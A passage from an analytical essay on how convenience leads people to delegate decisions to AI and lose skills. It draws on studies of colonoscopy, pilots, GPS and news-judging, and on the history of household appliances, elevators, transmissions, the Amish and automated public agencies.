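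These predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and the evidence from Claude doesn't test them. They suggest that competition mostly affects how quickly suppliers make delegation the default and how cautious they can be. User preferences would push even a sole supplier in the same direction, unless its business model or the law gave it a reason to resist.

### What it would cost to favor human decisions

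A supplier that wanted people to keep deciding could make that the default. For coding agents, this would mean bringing back approval prompts. If reading each command takes 50 cents' worth of a programmer's time, as in the earlier example, reading 100 a day would take $50 worth. Many users would turn the prompts off to save that time. They would then have neither their own review nor the automated one, so a default meant to keep people in charge could leave some of them less protected than they are now.

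Reserving a few decisions for people would burden them much less. Claude Code already does this for some actions. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself. Such a rule rarely interrupts people, and they may pay more attention when it does. The supplier has to know in advance which decisions to reserve. That is easier for leaking passwords than for choosing a statistical method that determines whether farmers keep their advisory service.

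A supplier could also set no default and make people choose. A new user could decide at the start whether she or an automated check will approve the agent's actions. This would take her a minute, and the supplier would learn what people want when nothing is preselected. But some people have no settled preference. When Virginia required residents to say whether they would donate their organs, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. A supplier can also steer the choice through its wording. *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* raises the question of whether changes that make a default more legitimate, such as disclosing its purpose, also make it less effective.

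For conversations, the equivalent would be an assistant that asks what the user values before giving a verdict. Sharma and colleagues propose training assistants on how users fare in the long term as well as whether they are satisfied at the time, and having them check in with users periodically. The supplier would have to follow users for weeks, collect more personal information and accept lower ratings in the meantime. Some users would find the questions patronizing, and someone in immediate danger needs help more than a discussion of her values. A supplier with rivals might lose customers to an assistant that simply answered. One without rivals could tolerate the complaints, but would still have to decide that people should do more of their own thinking than they had asked to.

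## Why taking decisions back becomes harder

A programmer who has turned off approval prompts can turn them back on with a keystroke, but by then she may be worse at spotting a bad command. People get no practice at a decision while a machine makes it. An organization may also find it harder to take a decision back because the staff who knew the work have left or moved to other jobs, nobody has updated the instructions for doing it by hand, and managers have stopped paying for training.

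### The price of going back

In the earlier example, a woman who decides well 90 percent of the time hands decisions worth less than $195 to an AI with an 88 percent success rate, and keeps the rest. Suppose each of her decisions is worth either $100 or $500. On a $500 decision, delegating would gain her $3.90, but the AI's extra mistakes would cost her $10, so she is $6.10 better off deciding for herself.

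But making the small decisions also kept her in practice. Suppose that after a year without them she decides well only 85 percent of the time. The AI is now three percentage points better than she is, which is worth $15 on a $500 decision, so she delegates decisions of that size too. Both choices to delegate make sense at the time, and neither is a response to competition.

To take the large decisions back, she would first have to recover her skill. If retraining costs $1,000 and then gains her $6.10 per decision, she would need about 164 decisions to recover the cost, or just over three years at one a week. This estimate excludes any poor decisions she makes while relearning. If the AI meanwhile improves to 89.5 percent, retraining will never pay for itself, because her advantage on a $500 decision shrinks to $2.50 and no longer covers her effort.

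She hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Delegating a $100 decision gains her $1.90, so if she faces at least four small decisions for every large one, she does better by delegating everything than by making every decision herself to stay in practice. But she now depends more on the supplier. When she decided well 90 percent of the time, she would have accepted a total cost of up to $2 for the AI's help with a $100 decision. At 85 percent, she would accept up to $7, so she would put up with a larger price increase, or more changes to the AI that she dislikes, than before.

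### Operators who face only the hard cases

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer controls a process and a human operator takes over if something goes wrong. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore handles the rare, difficult cases but loses the routine ones that would have kept her in practice.

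An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have spent months watching a screen may be beginners again. If they take over and the readings swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own adjustments. They also start without a feel for what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop that feel. And because operators of automated plants take over only when something is probably wrong, they need more skill than usual.

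The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. Classroom teaching can't fully replace it, because people remember little of what they never use. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

Some operators resisted losing their skills. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual control. They chose the extra work, perhaps partly because it was more interesting and kept them able to take over.

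### Why employers stop paying for practice

An employer could pay its staff to stay in practice, but it has less reason to do so as the AI improves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose workers cover for an AI when it is unreliable. Keeping less skilled workers involved lowers output now but preserves skill for later. A more reliable AI reduces both the need for that skill and the opportunities to use it.

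Suppose a public agency uses an AI to make decisions, each wrong decision costs it $500, and an employee takes over when the AI fails. Training her costs $1,000 a year and keeps her accuracy at 90 percent instead of 85, which saves an average of $25 each time she takes over. The training therefore saves money only if she takes over more than 40 times a year. If an improved AI fails only 20 times a year, a manager who wants to save money will cancel the training, even if no other agency has done so.

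This calculation assumes that failures arrive at a steady rate. A single long outage could send her a thousand decisions in a month, and a manager who budgets for an ordinary year will not have prepared for it. The manager may also give too little weight to the public's losses.

Cuts can affect new staff even more than existing ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that the tasks on which junior staff build their skills are among those most likely to go to AI first. An organization may then have nobody who ever learned to do the work, and would have to train people from scratch. These arguments predict how a cost-conscious employer would behave, but we would need budgets and staffing records to know how many employers behave this way.

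### How reliance and lost skill reinforce each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modeled a person who delegates more as her skill falls and loses more skill as she delegates. The model has no rivals. Her skill, θ, ranges from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of tasks she delegates. She improves by doing tasks and getting feedback, and she forgets when she delegates them:

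dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

Here Δ sets how quickly she forgets. She also compares her results with those of the AI, whose skill is θ*A*, and delegates more if it does better:

d*p*/dt = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ*A*)²]

The constant κ sets how quickly she changes her habits. If she always delegated 30 percent of her tasks and Δ were 2, her skill would settle at about 0.54. When she adjusts *p* to her results, however, she ends up either doing everything herself and becoming fully skilled, or delegating everything and losing the skill.

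How much she delegates at first determines which of these happens. Suppose she and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2. She will eventually delegate all her tasks if she starts by delegating more than a third of them, and none if she starts with less than a third. If both have a skill of 0.8, the threshold is only 11 percent. For any given level of human skill, a better AI makes her more likely to end up dependent on it.

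The extremes depend on strong assumptions. In the model, she responds to current results without foreseeing that she will lose skill. Anyone who works without AI eventually becomes perfect, so someone who keeps practicing always overtakes an imperfect AI. In a field where the AI is better than any human could become, delegating everything would give better results. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show a general pattern, not to predict particular numbers. They found the same pattern in several variants, including one in which she learns from the AI while delegating.

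*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a loss of skill that is harder to reverse. In its model, people with less skill also relearn more slowly, so someone who has lost nearly all of it barely improves even without the AI. The model also includes social pressure to delegate, so this result doesn't come from convenience alone. But its equations let skill grow back from any remainder, however small, which implies that recovery is very slow, and impossible only if no skill is left. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, predicts that people will lose fluency and depth but retain some knowledge of the task.

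### Doctors who work without AI again

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

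Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. If the AI caused the decline, a few months of using it on some days weakened a skill they had built over decades.

However, the study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the patients may have contributed. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to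 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, so there is no sign that they missed more of the growths that matter most.

A newer trial found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp at least five millimeters across in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after their use of AI.

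| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse afterwards than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may disappear once people work without AI again. If so, losing this skill does little to make giving up AI harder. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much, in which case they would have lost little skill. Their results are also compatible with a decline of about five percentage points. Some of the inexperienced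 doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies after giving up AI.

### Pilots and drivers

Pilots have used automation for longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practiced with both the autopilot and the system that tells pilots how to steer turned off.

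The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does for them, such as tracking the plane's position without a map display, choosing the next navigational step and recognizing failed instruments. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study that found a similar difference after pilots had stopped flying for four months. This matters for AI because people mostly use AI assistants for thinking. But the 2014 study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much their skills had declined.

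The pilots' performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation flew. People may therefore keep some skill if they supervise a machine attentively, but the experiments on complacency suggest that many won't stay attentive.

Manual control skills also fade without practice, even in pilots with thousands of hours of flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual landing approach and found that long-haul crews, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

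For drivers, the evidence is weaker. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. The researchers retested 13 of them about three years later, and those who had used GPS more since the first test showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The heavy users hadn't thought they had a poor sense of direction, which counts against the idea that bad navigators choose GPS. But people may misjudge their own ability, and 13 people is a very small sample.

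Miola, Muffato and colleagues combined 18 studies in *GPS use and navigation ability*. GPS use had a small negative correlation with people's knowledge of their surroundings (−0.18) and with their ratings of their own sense of direction (−0.25). It had no clear relationship with how well they found and followed routes. Of the studies they reviewed, 69 percent had a moderate to high risk of bias. Some tested only what people learned about a place while using GPS, which doesn't show whether they had lost a general ability to navigate.

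### Judging the news after a month with a chatbot

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes a study closer to everyday use of AI assistants. Over four weeks, researchers at the MIT Media Lab had 67 people judge whether news headlines and their accompanying pictures were real. Participants were 21 percent more accurate with help from a chatbot. By the fourth week, their accuracy without it had fallen by 15 percentage points, though about a quarter of them felt they were improving.

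The researchers classed a fifth of the participants as "Dependency Developers," who gradually moved from relying on themselves to accepting the chatbot's guidance. This fits the idea that reliance and lost skill reinforce each other. But MIT News mentions no comparison group that judged headlines for a month without a chatbot, so boredom or harder questions could explain some of the decline. The study also used only about 50 news items.

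Huang and Vishnoi cite other research on writing, programming and mathematics in which AI improved people's immediate work but left them remembering less or doing worse once they had to work alone. The effects varied between users. Some of these people may never have learned the skill, rather than having lost it. A programmer who once knew how to find a certain kind of bug may need only a reminder, while one who has always left it to AI may need a course.

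### Whether a lost skill matters

Losing a skill that nobody needs doesn't reduce anyone's power. If the AI is reliable and the woman can switch to an equally good one, she may have no reason to relearn how to make her $100 decisions. Not everyone needs every skill, either. A city can keep control of its water supply if a few engineers know how to run it by hand.

People can't always tell in advance which skills they will need. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most visible harm it discusses, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. But the decline is visible only if someone tests them without the AI, and the participants who felt they were improving at spotting false news would have seen no reason to ask for a test. A city that relies on a few engineers also has to keep paying them in years when the machine never fails.

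Another reply is that AI can teach. In the false-news study, guiding questions from a chatbot were associated with better unaided judgment later, although some of these strategies slowed people down at first. Valdemar Danry, one of the researchers, called this a trade-off between speed and effort. Someone who uses a chatbot to save effort will probably prefer one that just answers. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did better while they used AI, but the trial found no clear sign that they had learned from it.

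### Keeping skills through practice

People can also preserve a skill by using it regularly. Suppose that making one $100 decision a week herself would keep the woman's success rate at 90 percent. She gives up $1.90 each time, so the practice would cost her about $99 a year. It would pay for itself if she made at least 17 large decisions in that year. Practicing would be much cheaper than retraining, but she would have to start before she noticed a problem.

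Aviation has rules and guidance that don't rely on pilots' foresight. Casner and colleagues report that US pilots may fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but may fly by instruments, which demands more thought, after a gap of only six months. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, advises airlines on training and manual flying in *Flightpath Management* (2022). Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the regulator's published draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying.

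Other workplaces could adopt similar practices. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she also recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests that an AI system could assign some tasks to people to maintain their skills, even though the work would be slightly less efficient. The system could also give junior staff tasks just beyond their current ability.

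All of these measures require giving up some convenience. That is easy to justify in aviation, because passengers' lives depend on pilots' skills. It is harder to persuade an office to process one claim in twenty by hand when the machine is faster and the staff want to leave on time.

### The skills that control depends on

To keep control of work they have delegated to a machine, people need to be able to judge the results, set the aims and, if necessary, run the service without the machine. Research on deskilling covers some of these abilities more thoroughly than others.

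The false-news study came close to measuring whether people can judge results, since someone who can't recognize a false story will also struggle to notice when a chatbot endorses one. Casner and colleagues tested something similar by secretly disabling the system that warns pilots about failed instruments. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) infers from three waves of surveys that participants became less able to check answers, even on straightforward problems. By the last wave, they consulted AI on 74 percent of difficult problems. But the paper's figures for how well they could check complex answers are their own confidence ratings, which can be a poor guide to ability.

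The colonoscopy and piloting studies measured whether one trained person could do one task unaided. A hospital that lost its AI would also need enough doctors, a way to book patients, and records that staff could use without it. None of these studies tested a whole organization. A hospital could test itself by switching the AI off for a day each year, with safeguards for patients, and recording the delays and errors.

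None of them measured whether people become worse at setting aims, either. This is hard to test because there may be no right answer, as with the farming cooperative's definition of productivity. Researchers could ask people what they want from a decision before they delegate it, and again a year later. They could also check whether people can still explain their priorities and notice when the machine's choice conflicts with them. A different answer after a year wouldn't by itself show that people had lost the ability to decide what they want, because they may have changed their minds for good reasons.

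## What earlier labor-saving technologies show

AI assistants are too new to show how people change over decades of using them. Household appliances, elevators and automatic transmissions have a much longer record, and most of their users faced little competition. Their history can show how far convenience alone leads people to hand work to machines, how long that takes, and whether people ever take the work back. It is less informative about handing over judgment, because most of these machines took over a task but left people to decide its purpose.

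### Housework became easier but not much shorter

Between 1920 and 1960, millions of American families replaced the washboard, the broom and the icebox with electric appliances. Yet the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that women still spent as much time on housework as women in colonial times. Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?* reports that full-time housewives averaged 50 to 60 hours of housework a week both in the early 20th century and half a century later. Laundry took 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

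Families used the machines partly to replace servants. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of Americans in household service fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households grew by a fifth. Wives now vacuumed the floors that maids had once swept. Families also raised their standards. They moved to bigger homes, put two clean sheets on the bed each week instead of one, and washed whole shirts where men had once changed only the collar and cuffs.

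Researchers disagree about how much time appliances saved. Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women's Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*, review evidence that housework time fell much more when researchers count only cooking, cleaning and laundry than when they also count activities such as childcare and shopping. In Britain, middle-class women did more housework between the 1930s and the 1960s as servants became scarce, and working-class women later did less, so an average for all women hides both changes. *Appliances and their impact* uses a 1997 Australian survey that recorded which appliances people owned and how they spent their time. Women in homes with a given appliance rarely did less housework than women in homes without it, and sometimes did more, though this may be partly because families with a lot of washing are more likely to buy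 dryers.

In all of these accounts, the families kept control over what the housework was meant to achieve. A washing machine does the scrubbing, but someone in the house still decides what needs washing. Housewives chose to do more washing, and much of the effort they saved went into a cleaner house. Someone who saves an hour with an AI assistant might likewise spend it producing more reports.

### Why washing machines needed salesmen and television did not

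Early washing machines made laundry easier, but manufacturers still had to send salesmen door to door to sell them. *“Forced selling”, domesticity, and the diffusion of washing-machines in inter-war America* (Scott, 2020) explains that many better-off families already sent their clothes to a laundress or a commercial laundry, which spared them nearly all the work. The machines of the time still needed someone to feed each item through a wringer. Easy, a leading manufacturer, made 70 to 75 percent of its sales door to door in 1927, and its rival Maytag expected one sale for every six free demonstrations. By 1941, about three decades after electric washing machines appeared, 52 percent of American households owned one or could use one in their building.

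Home entertainment spread faster than housework appliances. Bowden and Offer (1994), in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time*, compared the United States and Britain from the 1920s onward and found that housework appliances did not shorten domestic work until television began to fill people's time at home. Scott and Pavlisa suggest that people value an hour of entertainment more than an hour of work saved. A whole family could enjoy a television, whereas a washing machine mainly helped the housewife, and a husband who controlled the money might put his own entertainment first. If people treat AI the same way, they may need less persuading to adopt an assistant that is pleasant to talk to than one that does their accounts.

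British governments slowed the spread of appliances by taxing them heavily and restricting credit. In a 1953 national survey, about 10 percent of households and other groups that pooled their income owned a washing machine. Ownership grew substantially in the 1970s, when taxes were much lower. A government can evidently delay a convenient technology for decades, but these governments did it to hold down consumer spending, not to preserve anyone's skills, and women did the extra housework.

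Cars changed housework in a way that no single family had chosen. As more housewives learned to drive, shops stopped delivering and doctors stopped making house calls. One expert estimated that by 1974 women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s. A family that preferred the old arrangement could sell its car, but that would not bring back the milkman or the butcher's van. This network pressure grew out of purchases that people made for their own comfort. The loss wasn't permanent, since home delivery has returned with online shopping.

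### Elevators without operators

People often cite automatic elevators as an example of public fear delaying a useful machine. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, describes how people around 1900 stepped into an elevator, saw no operator and walked straight out. In 1945 a strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to reassure passengers with a soothing recorded voice, a large red stop button and advertisements that showed children pushing the buttons. By Henn's account, the public took more than 50 years to feel comfortable with automatic elevators.

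Much of that delay had technical causes. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the historian Lee Gray, explains that the first push-button elevators suited private houses and small apartment buildings. They answered one call at a time and stopped reliably level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. In 1925 the manufacturer Otis designed a system that could collect several passengers on the way, but busy buildings did not usually install the version without an operator. Time's *GOODS & SERVICES* describes a later system that, according to Otis, made self-service practical in busy office buildings "for the first time." The date given for the first operatorless elevator therefore depends on the type of building. An engineer quoted in The Health Care Blog places it in Dallas in 1950.

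Tenants' fear helped keep elevator operators employed. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* cites a 1954 report in The New Yorker that owners were paying operators to run automatic elevators until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Once tenants did, the job disappeared quickly. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, by a union president's count in Realtime 1960s. Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 census, automation has eliminated only elevator operator.

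Building owners chose to automate elevators, and passengers went along with it. Owners may have competed for tenants, but even without competition they had a reason to automate, which was to save on wages. Otis estimated in 1927 that operators for two elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year. Passengers gave up very little, because they had always depended on someone or something else to drive the elevator and they still chose the floor.

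Elevator operators did lose power, and it passed to the building owners. In 1945 the operators could bring New York to a halt by striking, but within two decades most of their jobs were gone. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same process across a whole economy, with people losing influence once nobody needs their work. Something similar had already happened to telephone operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that AT&T mechanized more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, which eliminated most of the operators' jobs. Later generations of young women found other work, mostly in offices and services, so losing the bargaining power of one job did not shut them out of the economy.

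### Automatic transmissions in America and Europe

Drivers in the United States and Europe adopted the automatic transmission about 60 years apart, although it was available to both. General Motors made it a success with the Hydra-Matic in 1940, 35 years after an early attempt had failed, according to SlashGear's *Who Invented The Automatic Transmission*. Curbside Classic's *Automotive History How Many American Cars of the 1960s Had Manual Transmission* shows that most American buyers preferred automatics by the late 1950s. The US Department of Energy puts manuals at 9.7 percent of the market for the 2000 model year and 3.2 percent for 2011.

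In Europe, 89 percent of new cars had a manual transmission in 2000, according to Motor1's *Manual transmission*. The share was 78 percent in 2017, 55 percent in 2020 and 40 percent in 2021.

An automatic transmission saves a driver as much effort in Milan as in Detroit, so something else must explain the gap between Europe and the United States. Daily Kos' *Automatic Transmissions The History of A Great Innovation* (2018) points to Europe's higher gasoline prices, which mattered because older automatics used more fuel. SlashGear's *Why Manual Transmissions Are Still Popular In Europe (But Americans Prefer Automatic)* (2025) also mentions efficiency and adds the driver's sense of involvement. In the rule for delegating, the extra fuel expense raises the cost of using the machine (*cA*), and the sense of involvement raises the value of doing the job oneself (*v*).

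The share of manuals in Europe fell from 78 to 40 percent in four years as better automatics arrived, which suggests that cost had mattered more to drivers than a love of changing gear. But part of the fall comes from electric cars, which normally have no manual version, so some drivers gave up changing gear because they wanted an electric car. Few people have gone back. SlashGear reports a slight rise in American demand for manuals in the early 2020s, presumably from people who enjoy them.

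An automatic transmission makes many decisions on each trip, but it makes them to reach a speed the driver has chosen, and she can hear and feel at once if it picks the wrong gear.

### People who refuse

Some people knit, bake bread, sail or develop their own photographs because they like the effort, even though a machine would be faster. These hobbies keep skills alive in a small number of people, which may be all a society needs. They seldom reduce how much people delegate overall, because hobbyists pick only the tasks they enjoy and still buy, for example, the socks they don't want to knit.

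The Amish, a group of Christian communities in North America that keep some distance from the society around them, refuse more systematically, though they do not object to technology as such. According to The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, they care far more about what a device would do to the community than about how it works. Each church community decides for itself, often after watching how a device has affected its neighbors. Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, explains that they want every technology to reinforce values such as humility, equality and simplicity.

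The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* cites Donald Kraybill, a scholar of the Amish, who says their ban on owning cars keeps travel local and horse-drawn, so that people go on meeting face to face. But many Amish churches have accepted gas grills, LED lights for buggies and battery-powered tools.

Because the Amish give up cars as a community, their friends and shops stay within reach of a horse. A household that gave up its car alone would still be miles from both. The collective rule thus spares the Amish the network pressure that American housewives faced when deliveries stopped. In return, they accept extra work every day and give the community an authority over private purchases that most people elsewhere would resent.

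Competition has weakened these rules in at least one case. Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* explains that Amish carpentry shops began to allow powered hand tools because they could not compete as the trade industrialized. Without the shops, members would have had to take jobs outside the community. So a group that has resisted the convenience of owning cars relaxed its rules when its livelihoods were at stake. This fits the view that competition is harder to resist than convenience, although the gas grills suggest that the Amish also accept convenience when a device seems harmless.

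AI will be harder to judge in this way because one assistant can do so many things. The Amish have already faced a version of this problem with inverters, which supply household current. According to Peaceful Societies' summary of Wetmore's article, that current could also run a television or a computer. An assistant that a carpenter installs to write invoices can also advise him on his marriage. In Harrison Dupré's *Amish Romance*, Daniel Wengerd, a minister and business owner, says his community is "not just opening the door to anything," but he has used ChatGPT to write his wife a Valentine's note.

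Another difficulty, raised in Front Porch Republic's *Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country* (2026), is that companies would invent several new products in the time it took a community to discuss one. The article suggests judging whole categories instead. That would be quicker but cruder, because a program that checks bridge designs and one that writes love letters might fall into the same category.

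### Sleepwalking, devices and the tyranny of convenience

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that people sleepwalk through technological change. They think of a machine as a tool they can pick up and put down, so they ask only whether it works. Meanwhile, it changes how they work, travel and deal with each other, without anyone having decided whether they want those changes.

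The history of these machines gives good reason to doubt that people adopted them without thinking. Passengers walked out of elevators, housewives sent salesmen away, and European drivers kept their manual transmissions for decades. Winner could reply that they were thinking about their own purchases and not about the combined effect. A woman who bought a car in 1930 considered whether she wanted one, but had no occasion to consider whether the town should keep its delivery vans. That reply is convincing, but it points to a different problem. If each person chooses deliberately and the harm comes from the combined effect, warning individuals won't help much. They would need some way to decide together, as the Amish have.

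The philosopher Albert Borgmann described the "device paradigm" in *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984). A wood stove heated the house, but it also gave the family chores to do and a place to gather. Central heating supplies only the warmth, and its machinery is out of sight in the basement, where nobody needs to understand it. Borgmann thought that people who live among such devices become consumers of results and lose the practices that once structured their days.

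Cowan's history contains the best answer to Borgmann's argument about meaning. Someone had to chop the wood, shovel the ashes and scrub the sheets, and the people who did this work often had no choice and might not have missed it. A family with central heating can also gather around a dinner table instead of a hearth. Borgmann is more persuasive about dependence, since a household that does not understand its furnace has to rely on whoever repairs it, although the family still sets the temperature.

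*The Tyranny of Convenience* (2018), by Columbia law professor Tim Wu, comes closest to treating convenience as a force in its own right. Wu argues that convenience can override what people think they prefer. He writes that he would rather brew his own coffee but hardly ever does, because instant is so easy. He also argues that convenience makes the alternatives unthinkable, so that once people have used a washing machine, washing clothes by hand seems irrational to them. Wu adds that convenience builds on itself, since Amazon becomes more powerful and easier to use as more people use it.

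Wu concedes that making things easier often frees people, above all those with the hardest lives. The most serious objection to his argument follows from this concession. People who have tried both a washboard and a washing machine and refuse to go back may simply know which is better, so their refusal is poor evidence of tyranny. Wu's coffee example is stronger because he reports acting against his own preference, but it concerns a minor choice.

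Wu's Amazon example also combines convenience with market power. In a later interview, Columbia Magazine's *How Corporations Trap Us Inside ‘Convenience Cocoons’*, he puts more of the blame on companies, which try to offer so much in one place that customers never need to leave. Small nuisances, such as typing in a credit card number, then discourage them from switching. He says this is not fully coercive, but that the careful cultivation of monopoly power helps to keep people in. On this view, users' taste for ease is only part of the explanation, and the rest is deliberate business strategy.

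### Tasks handed over and judgments handed over

Convenience has often led to near-universal adoption when users had no rivals, and hardly anyone returned to the old way. This supports the first step of the proposed process and, for cars and deliveries, the claim that free choices can remove the alternatives. But people remember these machines because they succeeded. A fair test would include all the labor-saving devices that families tried and stopped using, but nobody has a full list of those.

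Earlier labor-saving technologies usually took decades to spread, which gave people time to see the effects on others. They spread slowly partly because they were expensive. In Britain in 1951, an average electric washing machine cost about five and a half weeks' wages for a male manual worker, and a refrigerator cost nine. Homes also needed wiring and plumbing. An AI agent costs perhaps $20 a month and runs on a phone that its user already owns, so these obstacles will do little to slow its adoption.

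The comparison with AI is weakest on what people hand over. Washing machines, elevators and transmissions all work toward an aim that a person sets and can easily check. Few earlier machines took over judgment, and most of those did so narrowly. *Woolworth Building Elevators* describes a dispatcher in the New York building who watched a board of lamps showing each elevator's position and passed a call to another car when the first could not stop. Automatic systems later took over this kind of judgment. The one in Time's report favored upward trips in the morning and downward trips at the end of the day. Few passengers are likely to have noticed the difference, and it did them no harm, because everyone wanted short waits and a manager could check them with a stopwatch.

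Drivers who use satellite navigation let it pick the route but still choose the destination. Employees who keep the default pension contribution leave a more important decision to someone else, though to an employer rather than a machine. Broadcasters used to decide what people could watch at eight o'clock. Streaming gave that choice to viewers, many of whom now leave part of it to a recommendation system. So convenience can also return decisions to people when the easier product offers more choice.

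People did not use these machines to decide what to want. Someone who asks an AI assistant whether to leave her husband, or how a farming cooperative should define productivity, is asking for help with the aim itself, and she has no simple measure, such as time saved, to check the answer against. The closest long-running precedent is people's deference to priests, doctors and lawyers, through which they have sometimes lost a good deal of influence over their own lives. But that influence went to other people in the same society, whom the public could argue with, regulate or replace.

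## Institutions without competitors: public agencies and monopolies

Public agencies and monopolies show what institutions do with convenient machines when they have no competitors. A company that keeps its clerks may lose customers to one that replaces them with software, but a government benefits office doesn't face that risk, because nobody else can pay out its benefits. For the same reason, claimants can't go elsewhere if the software handles their claims badly.

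### Two kinds of quiet life

In 1935 the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." A firm without rivals can take part of its advantage as ease instead of money. If its managers find deciding cases tiresome, they might gladly give the work to a machine. But managers who can't be displaced may also prefer to change nothing, because bringing in a machine means negotiating a contract, rearranging the work and telling staff that they will lose their jobs.

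Some evidence suggests that secure managers avoid change. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan studied American companies after some states passed laws that made takeovers harder, so managers had less to fear from new owners. They found that wages rose, especially for white-collar workers. Companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Managers like these would probably be slow to replace office staff with software.

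However, the laws protected managers from takeovers, not from competitors, so the study is better evidence about job security than about monopoly. AT&T faced little competition when it replaced telephone operators with automatic switching, though the change took decades.

A simple rule shows when each prediction should hold. A secure manager will automate when

*b* × *R* + *e* > *K*

Here *R* is the money the organization would save, *b* is how much each dollar of that saving is worth to her, *e* is how much the effort she would be spared is worth to her, and *K* is what she would pay to avoid the trouble of making the change.

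Suppose an AI system would save a public agency $2 million and spare its manager effort she values at $10,000, but she would pay $60,000 to avoid introducing it. If she gains nothing from the agency's saving, she keeps the clerks. If a minister rewards managers who cut costs, so that each dollar saved is worth five cents to her, the saving is worth $100,000 to her and she automates their work.

AI assistants could change this calculation by making *K* much smaller. Older government systems took years to build, but an official can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. If *K* fell to $5,000, the manager would automate to save herself effort, even with no reward for cutting costs, so her wish for a quiet life would no longer protect human decision-making.

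### From officials to systems

Agencies began handing decisions to computers long before AI assistants existed. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change in the Netherlands. "Street-level" officials deal with people directly and have a good deal of freedom to decide. In a "screen-level" agency, officials work through a computer that makes many of the decisions. In a "system-level" agency, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff design and manage the system, answer questions and deal with objections.

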